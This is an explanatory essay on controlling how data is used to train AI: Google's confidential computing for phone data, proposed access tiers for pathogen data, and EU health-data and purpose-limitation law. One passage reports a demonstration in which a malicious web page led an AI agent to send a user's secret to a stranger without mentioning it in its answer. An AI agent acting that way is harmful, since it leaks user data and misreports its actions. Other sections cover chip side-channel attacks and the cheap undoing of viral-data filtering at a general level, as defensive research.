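A hospital can lend records without giving the borrower a readable copy by encrypting them so that only a program it has approved, running on a secure chip, can decrypt them. Google has built a system like this, which it calls confidential federated computations, for data from Android phones ("federated" because the data comes from many separate devices). It announced the first use in March 2025, and by September 2026 it was training models this way.

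### How a chip vouches for a program

Whoever runs an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. Data centres usually divide a server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and a program called the hypervisor controls them all. SEV-SNP, a feature of some AMD chips, is designed to protect virtual machines even from a malicious hypervisor. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain that the chip encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has, and detects any tampering with that memory.

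Isolation alone would not reassure the sepsis patient, because a protected machine can run a dishonest program. The chip therefore also provides attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. It works roughly like this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the first piece of software it loads.
2. That software hashes the operating system before starting it, and the application is hashed in the same way.
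3. The chip signs the first hash with a key that AMD has certified, and the later hashes are chained to it.
4. Whoever is about to send data checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program they expect.

If the company had added a line to the sepsis program that saved a copy of every chart, the hash would be different and the hospital would not send the data. But attestation only identifies a program. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that software in a protected machine can still write to a disk or send data over a network, so somebody has to check what the software does.

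### One phone's upload

Suppose a woman in Jakarta types a slang word that isn't in the dictionary of Gboard, Google's keyboard app. Google wants to add new words that many people use, without learning who typed them or seeing words that only one family uses.

The phone stores the word. Later it downloads a public encryption key and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data, their order, their privacy settings and how often they may use each upload. In the original design, described by Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) in *Confidential Federated Computations*, a program called the ledger held the decryption keys and enforced the policy. The ledger kept a separate record for every upload, which made it too slow for large jobs, according to *Confidential Federated Compute*, Google Parfait's public description of the code. Google later replaced the ledger with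 a similar program, the key management service. Both programs run on secure chips.

The phone checks the key service's attestation and then encrypts the word. It ties the policy to the encrypted data, so nobody can later substitute a looser one. Google can store the upload but cannot read it.

To process the upload, a program sends its attestation to the key service, which releases the key only if the policy lists that program. For new words, the policy allows two steps. The first limits how many words each phone can contribute and adds up some of the counts. The second combines these counts, adds noise for differential privacy and drops every word whose count is too low. A readable result leaves the hardware only after the second step.

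The system has to count uses because noise protects people only if nobody can repeat the calculation. If the noise typically changes a count by 10, the average of 100 runs will typically be wrong by only 1. The key service keeps its record of past uses in the same memory as the keys, so if Google wiped the record to start over, it would lose the keys too.

A training run that crashes can restart without breaking this rule. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a run with 1,000 rounds that releases its weights every ten rounds. If it fails during round 206, it may resume from the state saved after round 200 or any later round. Resuming from an earlier point would release the weights for round 200 a second time, with different noise.

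A dishonest operator could also mix the woman's upload with thousands of invented ones and then subtract their contribution from the result. Differential privacy protects against this because the noise is large enough to hide one phone's contribution even if every other phone is fake.

Deletion is less certain. The keys needed to read the uploads expire after a set time, but the chips have no trusted clock. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could keep data readable for longer than promised by supplying the wrong time.

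### What outsiders can check, and who has

Google publishes the source code of the key service and the processing programs, with instructions that let anyone build exactly the same program files. It also records signatures of the programs and policies in Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without leaving evidence. A phone uploads data only if both the key service and the policy are in the log.

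An outsider can therefore list every program that could ever read any phone's uploads, build those programs and compare the hashes. Unlike OpenSAFELY's public log, which records the jobs researchers have run, Google's lists the programs that may run. A program that isn't on the list can't get the keys to decrypt the data, so the restriction applies before any processing.

The published code does not cover everything on the phone. Eichner and colleagues note that the apps that collect the data may be proprietary. The design would let phones require a second signature from an independent auditor, but Google was not using that option as of the paper's March 2025 update.

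Google has invited outside researchers to examine the system, but no independent audit of it seems to be public. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of a related Google service, Private AI Compute, including the code that matches programs to the public log. A review of a comparable system at Meta suggests what an audit might find. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them serious, found in 12 weeks of work. One serious issue was that the system could not guarantee that an attestation was recent.

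### From counting words to training models

Google has reported four main uses:

| Reported | Use | Scale | Privacy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Finding new words for Gboard | 3,600 Indonesian words in two days | ε = 1.10 per phone per week |
| October 2025 | Sorting transcripts from the Recorder app by topic | Up to about 100,000 inputs per batch | ε = 1 per user |
| May 2026 | Measuring how well Android's SafetyCore detects unwanted content | Not reported | Not reported |
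| September 2026 | Training Gboard's language models | 11.8 million uploads (English), 17.8 million (Japanese) | About ε = 3.7 for the best English model |

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) gives the first setting, ε, as ln 3, which means no result is more than three times as likely with the woman's data as without it. This is much stricter than the ε of 10 per day that Google's previous method guaranteed against a server that looked at individual uploads. But the new limit applies to each week separately, so in the worst case the combined results from four weeks of uploads could be 81 times as likely with her data as without it.

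In the Recorder project, Gemma 3, an open Google language model, reads people's transcripts inside the secure hardware and assigns each one to a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting", and only noisy totals come out (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). Lagzdin and Ramage describe the privacy guarantee as applying to each user, but *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that treats every upload as separate. The two descriptions agree only if each user uploads once in the period covered. Otherwise the limit is looser for people who upload often, as it was for the hospital patient with 12 records. An auditor would need to check how often phones upload as well as the value of ε.

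Neither of these projects trained a model. Gboard's models had trained on phone data before, but the phones calculated the changes to the weights themselves and had to be available at the right moment. In one such 38-day run, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed. With the new system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. Daly and colleagues collected 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese model in about six days and used all of them. But raw typing data now leaves the phone, so its privacy depends much more on the hardware.

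Google also tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. People typed about as fast with it as with the existing model and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months. On zCDP, a scale suited to long training runs, the reported privacy loss was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old model. If each guarantee may fail with a probability of one in a million, a standard conversion gives ε of about 3.7 and 6.6. One phone's data could then make a result at most about 39 times as likely, down from about 730 times. This limit is still much looser than the one for word counts.

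The largest model trained this way has 10 million weights, which is plenty for a sepsis predictor, but Foresight is 24 times larger. Tandon (2026), in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, says that Google's production work on transcripts runs only on ordinary processors, and that limited speed and memory make larger models difficult. Daly and colleagues expect to need AI chips to train much larger models.

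### Purpose as a list of programs

Van Overveldt and Ramage write that phones can be confident their data "cannot be used for any other purpose". A purpose here is in effect a list of approved programs. An auditor can check that list exactly, because a program's hash either matches or does not, whereas the planning test requires modeling what the operator wanted. For the encrypted copy, this also comes close to the "nothing else" that the sepsis patient asked for, since a program that is not on the list never gets a key.

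But the list may not limit what an analyst can ask. In the Recorder project, the policy fixes the privacy settings and the number of uses but not the prompt given to the language model. Tandon summarises this as "Any prompt in" and a private histogram out. An analyst could ask one week what topics the recordings cover and the next week how many speakers criticise the government. Phones would upload under the same policy, and the public log would not change. The noise would hide each speaker's answer, but someone could still use the totals against a group, as the US Army used census tables in 1942.

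The training system's policy is more specific. It contains the complete Python program, so anyone can read how the program adds noise. One published example will not run if the privacy loss would exceed 0.58. However, when the program runs, it may load settings and a private function that processes each person's data. Google allows this so that developers can keep their methods secret. The privacy guarantee still holds because the function receives only one person's data at a time and the program adds noise afterwards.

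The guarantee of purpose may no longer hold. For the sepsis model, such a function could turn each chart into a set of measurements and an outcome to predict. The company could load a function that picks out sepsis as the outcome, or one that picks out the cost of the hospital stay, and the published program, its hash and its attestation would be the same in both cases. Depending on how the program is written, the company might also be able to load billing files that the hospital never declared.

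The hospital could prevent this by approving only a policy that fixes both the function and the settings. A doctor who can read code, or a programmer working with a doctor, could then see that the model learns to predict sepsis from vital signs. They would still have to judge whether that serves the stated aim, because neither the chip nor the key service can. Once the trained weights leave the hardware, the policy no longer controls them.

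Shiina and colleagues propose a design that gives users more information. Before any of a user's data leaves the secure hardware, the system must record the exact data, its recipient and the stated reason in a log the user can inspect. In one demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to a stranger. The agent's answer did not mention the disclosure, but the log showed the secret and where it had gone. Recording disclosures made tasks take about 0.5 percent longer. The log proves what the provider disclosed but not that the provider's stated reason is true, though a user could compare that reason with the data disclosed.

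### Meta's labels

Meta's Policy Zones, the software in the banana example, restricts data by purpose rather than by program. If a job reads a table labelled as banana data and combines it with prices in a new table, the new table needs the banana label too. If a later job tries to copy that table into the forbidden banana-bread system, the software blocks the copy. Engineers can exempt a flow when they decide that it does not really pass the data on.

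The same idea can cover AI training, because a training job reads tables and writes a file of weights. In 2025 Meta's engineers described tracing the links between datasets, training jobs and models, largely from the jobs' configuration files. If the weights inherit the label of the training data, the software can also restrict which products use the model, but only while the weights stay inside Meta's systems. Google's system does not try to restrict how a result is used after releasing it.

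Meta's labels are closer than Google's policies to what people mean by purpose, and they cover data that a large company already holds and uses every day. However, outsiders can test Google's policies themselves, but they have to take Meta's word for almost everything about Policy Zones. Although Meta has published explanations of the software, a user's phone cannot check the labels on her data before uploading it, and she cannot see which data flows engineers have exempted. A regulator with a legal right to inspect Meta's systems could learn much more.

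The two approaches could work together. A hospital could use labels to find every copy of its records in its own systems, and secure hardware for the copy it lends to the company.

### Copies that never enter the system

Encryption protects only the copy that the phone encrypts. The app that collected the woman's words could also send them elsewhere in readable form, and the key service would have no record of it. Eichner and colleagues publish the phone code that encrypts and uploads data, but secure hardware that could prove what the rest of an app does is not widely available on phones. They consider publishing code the best option for phones for now.

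This matters less for the sepsis patient. The hospital needs to keep her chart to treat her and already has a duty to protect it. If the hospital encrypts the records itself, the company never has a readable copy to leak. The remaining risk is that the hospital, or an earlier borrower, has already given the records to someone else.

### Attacks on the chips

Even without reading the data, an operator can learn something about it from how a program behaves. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Google employees, describes six such leaks, known as side channels. One was the length of encrypted messages. Suppose a dishonest insider fills a batch with fake users who all report apps on Android phones, then adds one real user. In an early version of the software, the message was 190 bytes long if the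 real user reported one of the same combinations of app and phone, and 217 bytes if she reported Reddit on an iPhone, so the insider could tell the two cases apart without decrypting anything.

Google now adds a random amount of padding to these messages. Bell-Clark and colleagues also propose a way to hide how much memory a program uses. They leave the other four leaks, including the timing of messages and the pattern of memory access, to future research. *Lost in the Pages* (2025), a study of code running on AMD's secure chips, reports that the chips still expose as many as 228 performance counters to the hypervisor. The formal limit on ε covers only the published result, so an auditor who quotes it assumes that nobody exploits these leaks.

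Physical attacks can do more damage. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using equipment costing less than $1,000. It worked on recent chips from Intel and AMD. On the Intel chips, it recovered keys used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key could forge a valid-looking attestation for a program that was not running on secure hardware.

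Eichner and colleagues did not design their system to resist physical attacks because, they said, such attacks need "a very high degree of sophistication" and have no known remedy. The first reason now looks weak. The need for physical access to the server still stops nearly all outsiders, but Google runs the data centres, and the system is supposed to protect people from Google too.

Users also have to trust the chip maker, which certifies the signing keys. Google argues that this divides the trust. According to Eichner and colleagues, the privacy promise holds as long as either the hardware works as claimed or nobody on Google's side is trying to break it. That is better than an ordinary database, where one dishonest administrator may be able to breach privacy alone. Cheu and colleagues state openly that the chip maker and the service provider must be independent and must not collude. This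 condition will be harder to meet if Google moves the work to its own AI chips, which Lagzdin and Ramage mention as a future step, because Google would then be both chip maker and service provider.

Google's strongest response is to depend less on the chips. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding new side channels, so they add a layer of cryptography that still protects individual data if the hardware fails. In simplified form, each phone adds a secret number to its count before sending it. The server adds up the messages, and small committees of other phones help it subtract the total of the secret numbers without revealing any single one. Even inside the secure hardware, the server can read only the sum, with noise already added.

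This answers much of the objection for SafetyCore, which needs only totals. It does not yet protect the new training method for Gboard's models, because that program has to decrypt people's typing data to learn from it. A sepsis model trained the same way would need decrypted patient charts inside the chip, so the hospital would still have to trust the hardware and the people with access to it.

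## Access tiers for pathogen data used to train AI

The hospital's precautions all protect the patients in its records. Data about a dangerous virus may not describe any person, but a model trained on it might help someone make the virus spread faster. In February 2026, researchers in biosecurity, law and machine learning proposed sorting biological data by how much it could add to a model's ability to help with such work, and keeping the most hazardous data in secure enclaves. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details, and a shorter version for policymakers appeared in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*.

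Statistical agencies also use access tiers to keep individuals hidden, but they don't mind if a model learns general patterns. With pathogen data, the general patterns are the worry. A model could learn what makes a family of viruses spread without memorising any one experiment, and it would then pass the leakage tests that enclave staff run on weights. Differential privacy wouldn't help much either, because it leaves patterns shared by thousands of records largely intact. Output checking also works differently, because although averaging over more people reveals less about each of them, averaging over more experiments gives a more reliable finding, and perhaps one more useful to somebody planning harm.

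### What each tier covers

The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. The numbering imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems have no other connection.

| Level | Data | Who gets access | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
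| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities | Also hardware keys and watermarks |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with an approved use | Also a secure enclave and decoy data |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Users who pass a prior screening | Also stricter identity checks and records of where data came from |

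Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to stay at level 0. The rules would cover only newly created data. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification.

Suppose a vaccine developer wants to train a model on level 3 data to predict which changes would let a virus escape a vaccine. She proves her identity, gets her project approved and signs an agreement to use the data only for that project. She then brings her code to an isolated computer that accepts no connections from the internet. When she asks to take results out, the staff check them for dangerous biological information and privacy problems.

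A researcher who trains a model in an enclave may not be able to take it out. Bloomfield and colleagues want enclaves to bar the export of raw weights from any model trained on "high-hazard content", because a model's capabilities transfer with its weights. They do not specify which levels count as high-hazard. They also suggest safety evaluations before a model leaves, so some models could apparently be exported.

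As with the sepsis weights, an auditor could check compliance with this export ban without deciding why anyone trained the model. The ban is also more useful here than a safeguard inside the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models cannot recognize intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on external controls. An enclave could still let approved people query the model, but its staff would then have to judge whether each answer was safe to release, which is much harder than checking that a table cell covers at least three firms.

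### Models trained without viral data

The proposal assumes that a model cannot easily acquire an ability without the relevant data. Two biological models provide some early evidence for this. ESM3's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the open version's training data, and Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. Both models did poorly on tasks involving the excluded viruses, but nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with the missing data.

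In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues published a controlled comparison, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights to fill in hidden parts of a protein, much as a language model fills in missing words. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

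One test scored how well a model ranked the effects of changes to a protein, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, withholding viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged. The drop was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 without viral proteins.

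These results partly answer a concern in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which warned that developers would mainly have to exclude "large swaths of data", while the best models use all the data available. Removing only proteins from viruses that infect people cut the training entries by 0.11 percent, and removing all viral proteins and their close relatives cut them by 4.8 percent. In a model with 650 million weights, the broader filter increased errors on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much as the narrower one.

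The evidence has limits. Most of the loss came from one virus family, and withholding the data made hardly any difference for some others. The team used only one type of model and trained each model only once. The tests measured skill at prediction, and nobody has a reliable way to convert those scores into a risk of harm.

### Restoring the missing ability for under $80

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the withheld proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this training took at most 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $79. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each unit of data), the original training took over 200 times as much computing and would have cost roughly $19,000 at the same price.

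In language models, filtering has held up somewhat better than other safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered text appeared to resist more retraining than earlier researchers had tried. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo that filter for less than $100. Their estimate matters because some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

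The finding counts against filtering but gives some support to the tiers. The $79 covers computing for an attacker who already has the withheld data. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some families of viruses, the model's performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that a model cannot simply infer the missing data from the rest. (Maiwald and another of the researchers, Oliver Crook, also helped write the tier proposal.) But further training on data that had passed the filter still closed 63 percent of the gap on one measure. Controls on hazardous data would therefore make such abilities harder to acquire, but would not rule them out.

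### Much of the data is already public

Maiwald and colleagues took the withheld proteins from public databases, where an attacker could also find them. US law does not prevent such access. Judd (2026) explains that the federal programme for the most dangerous pathogens regulates physical possession of them but not access to their genetic sequences, many of which remain in public databases such as GenBank. Restricting new level 1 data would do little to limit access to the viral sequences already there.

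Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their rules would not cover existing data. They focus more on functional data, which links a virus's genes to what the virus does, such as how easily it spreads. Scientists have to measure this in a laboratory, which takes money and expertise. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by several of the same researchers, also identifies the lack of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models.

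This is a good reason to concentrate on levels 3 and 4, but the barrier may not last. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict, from sequences alone, how well viruses survive and reproduce. They say the tiers will need revision if models can learn enough that way. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* adds that machines increasingly do laboratory work, and that people can rent them remotely. More people could then produce their own functional data without applying to an enclave.

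Critics cited in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* doubt the basic assumption behind access tiers, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The controlled comparison suggests that these critics are wrong about some virus families and may be right about others.

### Training large models inside an enclave

Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY as one of the enclaves that show their approach can work, but concede that none of these examples involve large AI training runs. They suggest special computing clusters or partnerships with big cloud companies, and want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

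Training inside an enclave seems manageable for many biological models. At the speed Maiwald and colleagues report, eight H100 chips could train their largest model from scratch in about 25 days. Foresight's researchers used the same number of chips inside a health service enclave. Much larger models would need computing power that few enclaves have. A developer who wanted to train a general model on pathogen data would also have to bring the rest of its training data into the enclave.

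The proposal also relies on confidential computing, the kind of secure hardware that Google uses for phone data. Bloomfield and colleagues say that durably hiding sensitive data while scientists work with it "may be very difficult or impossible". The operators of an enclave at the top levels would therefore still have to trust its users with much of the data they see.

### Slower research, especially in an outbreak

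Access controls can also slow down useful science. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees decide who may use human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months and that scientists often cannot appeal. They want guaranteed deadlines for decisions, appeals to a neutral body and clear rules from an independent Pathogen Data Board.

Clear rules will be hard to write. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policies for leaving too much to individual judgement, because scientists must decide whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 also use that phrase, but they call the tiers preliminary and expect the Board to replace such wording with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

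Delays would do the most damage at the start of an outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia applies the proposal to January 2020. Scientists openly shared the new virus's first genome on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells. Vaccine companies were using such findings before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

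Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would become, so a panel would have had to decide without that evidence. The exception would work better if it took effect automatically, for example whenever a health authority reported an unknown virus spreading between people. The panel could then decide whether to restore the restrictions. This would make some hazardous data public, but it would do so during an outbreak, when the data can save the most lives.

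Academic incentives may also work against the proposal. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) argues that universities promote researchers for publishing open code and weights, and that few committees would give equal credit for a model with restricted access.

### The same training for vaccines and weapons

The vaccine developer and an attacker may want the same model, one that identifies which changes let a virus escape immunity. The developer would use it to design a vaccine against those changes, while the attacker would use it to make them. Their training logs could be identical, as with the honest and dishonest sepsis companies.

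The proposal mostly avoids this problem by checking the people and projects before training starts and controlling what leaves the enclave afterwards. It also includes monitoring for warning signs, such as a scientist downloading an unusual amount of data a week before leaving a job. None of this would reliably catch an approved scientist with a hidden aim who behaved normally. The vaccine developer also has to take some predictions out of the enclave to make a vaccine, and those may be the ones an attacker would want. The controls reduce the number of people who could misuse the model but cannot limit the model to defensive use.

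### What had been adopted by late 2026

No government, database or developer appears to have adopted the tiers by late 2026. Developers had already begun to filter their own training data, as with ESM3 and Evo 2, but the filtering was voluntary and left the data available to everyone else. In December 2025 Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's lead authors, asked Congress to have the White House science office draw up a framework for biological data controls (Pannu (2025)).

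The White House took a different approach the following July with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bans federal funding for the kinds of research the government considers most dangerous. These include experiments that make pathogens more harmful, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A funding ban does not directly bind privately funded laboratories, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues want data rules that bind every scientist. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the United States still has no single federal law on biosecurity.

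American rules would matter a great deal because most data at the higher levels comes from the United States, according to Lawfare's summary of a discussion of the proposal. But federal policy also encourages scientists to train AI on far more data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the Genesis Mission, a White House programme announced in late 2025 to build AI systems trained on massive scientific datasets.

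## Holding a finished model to its purpose: European health data law and US deletion orders

Enclaves and access tiers control a model only until an outsider has a copy of the weights. After that, keeping the model to its declared purpose requires a law that binds the new holder, a regulator who can order deletion, or weights that work for only one task.

### A depression model on an insurer's hotline

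In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier describe how a medical model could legally end up at an insurer. In their hypothetical example, psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings and anonymised medical records to a research group at a university hospital because they want to improve treatment. The group uses the data to train a model that detects depression or anxiety from speech. It then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its telephone hotline.

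If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict the sale, but it does apply when the insurer uses the model on a caller, because a predicted illness is personal data about them. The insurer can ask for consent, though, and applicants who refuse may not get a policy. The insurer could also build the model into a larger one that outputs only a price. A prediction of depression would then raise the premium without anyone storing or seeing it.

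The callers were never in the training data, so a patient who volunteers her voice helps create a tool that can be used on almost anyone whose voice can be recorded. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want the law to control who holds such a model and for what purpose, instead of relying on individual callers to complain. Callers could rarely do so, because they would have to know about the model and prove what it had done to them.

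The hospital could also pass the anonymised recordings to the insurer, which could then train its own model. UK Biobank, a large collection of health data for research, has already shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

### When the GDPR stops applying to a model

Much depends on when weights count as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers a request from the Irish regulator and sets out a test for AI models. Some models can never pass, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, because they exist to reproduce personal data. For other models trained on personal data, two things have to be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

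- Someone with direct access to the model extracts personal data about that person from it.
- Someone obtains such data by sending the model queries, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators have to consider every method reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have the model. They look at how the developer chose and prepared the data, whether the training method limits memorisation, and how the model withstood attacks, and none of these factors is decisive alone. The developer has to document all this, and a regulator who finds the documents unconvincing can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

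The EDPB also considers what happens to a model if the developer had no legal basis for training it:

| State of the model | Who uses it | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Contains personal data | The developer | Regulators decide case by case whether later use is unlawful too |
| Contains personal data | A buyer | The buyer should have checked whether the developer trained it lawfully |
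| Anonymous | Either | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its use |

Under the GDPR, an insurer that buys the sepsis model has to ask where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach, but only if the model leaks patients' records. Good privacy protection therefore makes it easier to reuse the model for another purpose.

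Even if the model is anonymous, regulators can still penalise the developer for the unlawful training. The measures the EDPB lists range from a fine to an order to erase the dataset or even the model. These measures must be proportionate, and a regulator may accept retraining instead of erasure. It is less clear whether an erasure order could cover copies the developer had already sold.

The opinion also expressly excludes the sepsis patient's main concern, which is whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. It covers only training without a legal basis. In the depression example, the hospital had a valid basis for everything it did with the recordings, so nothing in the table would apply.

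A model can also lose its anonymous status. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines, data becomes personal again if better attacks make identification likely enough. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests a model, finds no significant leak and releases it. A patient then withdraws her consent and asks for erasure. If the company has deleted its training data by then, nobody can compare the model with one trained without her records.

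### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change the definition of personal data. Information that could identify someone would not necessarily count as personal. A company that bought the sepsis weights might then have found it easier to argue that the GDPR did not cover them. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

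The member states agreed, and the position they adopted on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition, White reports, though the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) still presents the reform as simplification. The position would also make training easier by allowing developers to use sensitive data, including health data, under new safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the member states want to simplify most uses of data, often at the expense of privacy. The privacy group noyb's *AI* calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and says that governments have passed it, although they have agreed only on a negotiating position.

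Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs have proposed to the privacy rules. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org's page on the subject, *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the GDPR changes as planned. None of the changes White describes would tie a finished model to the purpose of its training data.

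### A purpose that stays with the weights

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that. Their main rule would allow people to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The rule would apply whether or not the weights are anonymous, and it would bind everyone who later obtains them. A companion rule would require anyone who trains a model on data from elsewhere, even anonymised data, to find out why the data was collected and keep to that purpose.

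In practice, a developer would first check that the model's purpose fits the data's and then assess how others might misuse the model. If the model could be used for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, the developer would have to register it in a public database. Anyone who wanted to publish its weights would need permission from an authority, which could refuse and instead require "hosted access", a query service open only to suitable users and purposes.

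The EU's AI Act does not hold a finished model to its original purpose. It regulates systems by the intended purpose their provider declares and does not treat selling a model for a new use as a risk in itself. Under the text that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier analysed, the provider of a high-risk system has to document why the data was originally collected, but the system's purpose does not have to match the original one. An insurer could therefore comply by stating accurately that its pricing model came from psychiatric research.

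One objection is that nobody would enforce the rule. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves call the GDPR's version of purpose limitation "rather toothless", partly because companies judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible. They expect registration and a supervisory authority to do better, but registers work only if companies fill them in. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five of these summaries by 12 January 2026. Many major developers had released updated models, but none of them had published a summary. Penalties for missing summaries began only in August 2026, so the low count may reflect voluntary compliance more than what a regulator can achieve.

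The rule would still make it easier for an auditor to show a breach. At present, finding the sepsis weights on an insurer's server does not prove a breach, because the insurer may lawfully own them. If the weights were registered for hospital care only, finding them there would be strong evidence of a breach, and the auditor would not have to work out anyone's motives. But someone would have to search the server, and the insurer might have built the model into a larger one in which it was no longer recognizable.

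Other critics say that purpose limitation stifles research, because the point of collecting large datasets is to find things nobody expected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that people will stop volunteering data if the results may be used against them. They would not extend the AI Act's duties to research projects, and would limit a model's purposes only once it has been trained. EU law already gives research special freedom to reuse data, and they argue that models built with that freedom should stay in research.

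This answers the objection in the insurance case, but not in every case. If the depression model turned out to detect early Parkinson's disease, a strict reading of the main rule would forbid that use because the patients gave their recordings for psychiatry, although few of them would mind. The proposal is inconsistent here, since in places it requires only a compatible purpose. That looser rule would probably allow the Parkinson's test, but it would bring back the arguments about compatibility that weakened the GDPR's rule. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of a 2025 talk by Mühlhoff, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, still refers to "developing criteria" for which models to register, monitor and restrict.

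### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, comes close to an only-for rule for health data. It came into force in March 2025 and will require hospitals, insurers and other holders of health data to make it available for research and other approved uses, through public authorities called health data access bodies. Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic data, from March 2031.

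Article 53 lists the permitted purposes, which include public health, official statistics, teaching, better treatment and scientific research related to health. Research expressly includes training and testing algorithms, and it may lead to a commercial product. Article 54 then says that users may process the data only for the purposes in their permit, and it names some that no permit can allow:

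- Decisions that harm people on the basis of their health data.
- Job offers, insurance terms or loan conditions that discriminate on the basis of the data.
- Advertising and marketing.
- Developing harmful products, such as tobacco or weapons.

To apply under these rules, the sepsis company would have to say which data it needs and for how long, what it will do with the data, who will benefit, and how it will prevent any other use. The access body has three months to decide, and can take three more. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once. Access bodies have to publish the permits they issue, so the declared purpose would be on record before training began, and the doctors who were surprised by Foresight would have had an official place to look for it.

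People can opt out of this use of their data without giving a reason. But an opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued, so a patient who objected after the sepsis company received its permit would be too late to stop the training.

The company then works in a secure enclave, which the Regulation calls a secure processing environment. Only the people named in the permit can enter, and they normally see codes in place of patients' names. The operator must log what they do and keep the logs for at least a year. An auditor could use these logs to check which records the training run used, and would have good evidence of any other use of the enclave's copy of the data. The logs do not cover the original records, which the hospitals keep.

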